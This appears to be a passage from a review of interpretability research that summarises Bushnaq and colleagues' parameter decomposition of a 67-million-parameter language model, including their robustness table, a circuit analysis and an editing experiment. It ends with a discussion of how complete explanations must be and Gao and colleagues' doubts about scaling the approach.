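Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. Most parts responded to recognisable kinds of input. Those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that individual heads are often the wrong unit of explanation.

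Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict which parts matter for each input. It should then be possible to remove the other parts, fully or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. This test is stricter than removing them all at once, because two parts that cancel each other might be removable together even though removing either one alone changes the output. Without the stricter test, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training example and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, while revealing nothing about how the model works. Because there are too many combinations to try them all, they used random ones and others that an algorithm chose to do as much damage as possible.

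The parts reproduce the model's behaviour to different degrees, depending on what happens to those marked unimportant:

| Version of the model | Error on ordinary text (nats) | Share of the original training needed to reach the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
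| Only parts with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The gap between the two models looks small when measured by probability but large when measured by training. With an error of 2.94 instead of 2.71, the reduced model gives the correct next token, on average, about 80% of the probability that the original does. But the original reached an error of 2.94 after only 12% of its training. Most of training goes into small improvements, and the reduced model mainly loses these.

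A larger weakness is that parts marked unimportant on an input can still matter a great deal when certain combinations of them are weakened. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging way to weaken these parts, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats. After 320 steps they differed by 40 nats, and the output bore almost no relation to the original.

A small circuit can be sufficient in isolation and still leave out most of what the network does. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 parts that predicts the bracket when all other parts are off. Two of the 14 clearly matter in the full model, since removing both lowers the probability to 0.046. But the circuit fails completely when the algorithm can set how strongly the other parts are active. Under this harder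 test, even the similar prediction just after "u" needed 162 parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing the output of one part so that the model would complete text emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional method trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

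Even the larger circuits do not fully explain a prediction. They record how strongly each part influenced others on a particular input, but not the rule by which the parts combine, so nobody could calculate the model's output from them without running the model. Gao and colleagues describe similar gaps in the circuits that Ameisen and colleagues traced in commercial-scale models in 2025. Those circuits do not fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to, and the connections that hold across prompts are so noisy that researchers have to work out a new circuit for each prompt.

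### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a mostly faithful explanation is usually good enough. They say the supposedly inactive parts do contribute something to every output, but this matters only when someone removes very particular combinations of parts on very particular inputs. Leaving these parts out makes the description much shorter and keeps its predictions accurate in almost all the cases people care about. They suggest judging a decomposition by whether it withstands the changes researchers would realistically make. Demanding complete robustness could rule out explanations that are correct in every useful sense, because a determined search can combine many traces of random interference into a large effect. They say they do not know how much robustness is enough, or whether their present decomposition has it.

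This is close to Simon's case for near-decomposability, and it also depends on the neglected interactions staying weak. That assumption seems reasonable for studying how a model usually closes brackets. It is much less reassuring for ruling out a rare and harmful behaviour, because an unusual input might produce an unusual combination of activity even when nobody has removed a part.

Gao and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the approach will extend to more capable models. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect their method to produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviour, which people might need automated help to understand. They also suggest that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case better tools would not help, because there would be no short list of parts and interactions to find. As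 a more modest goal, they propose explaining a model only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception.
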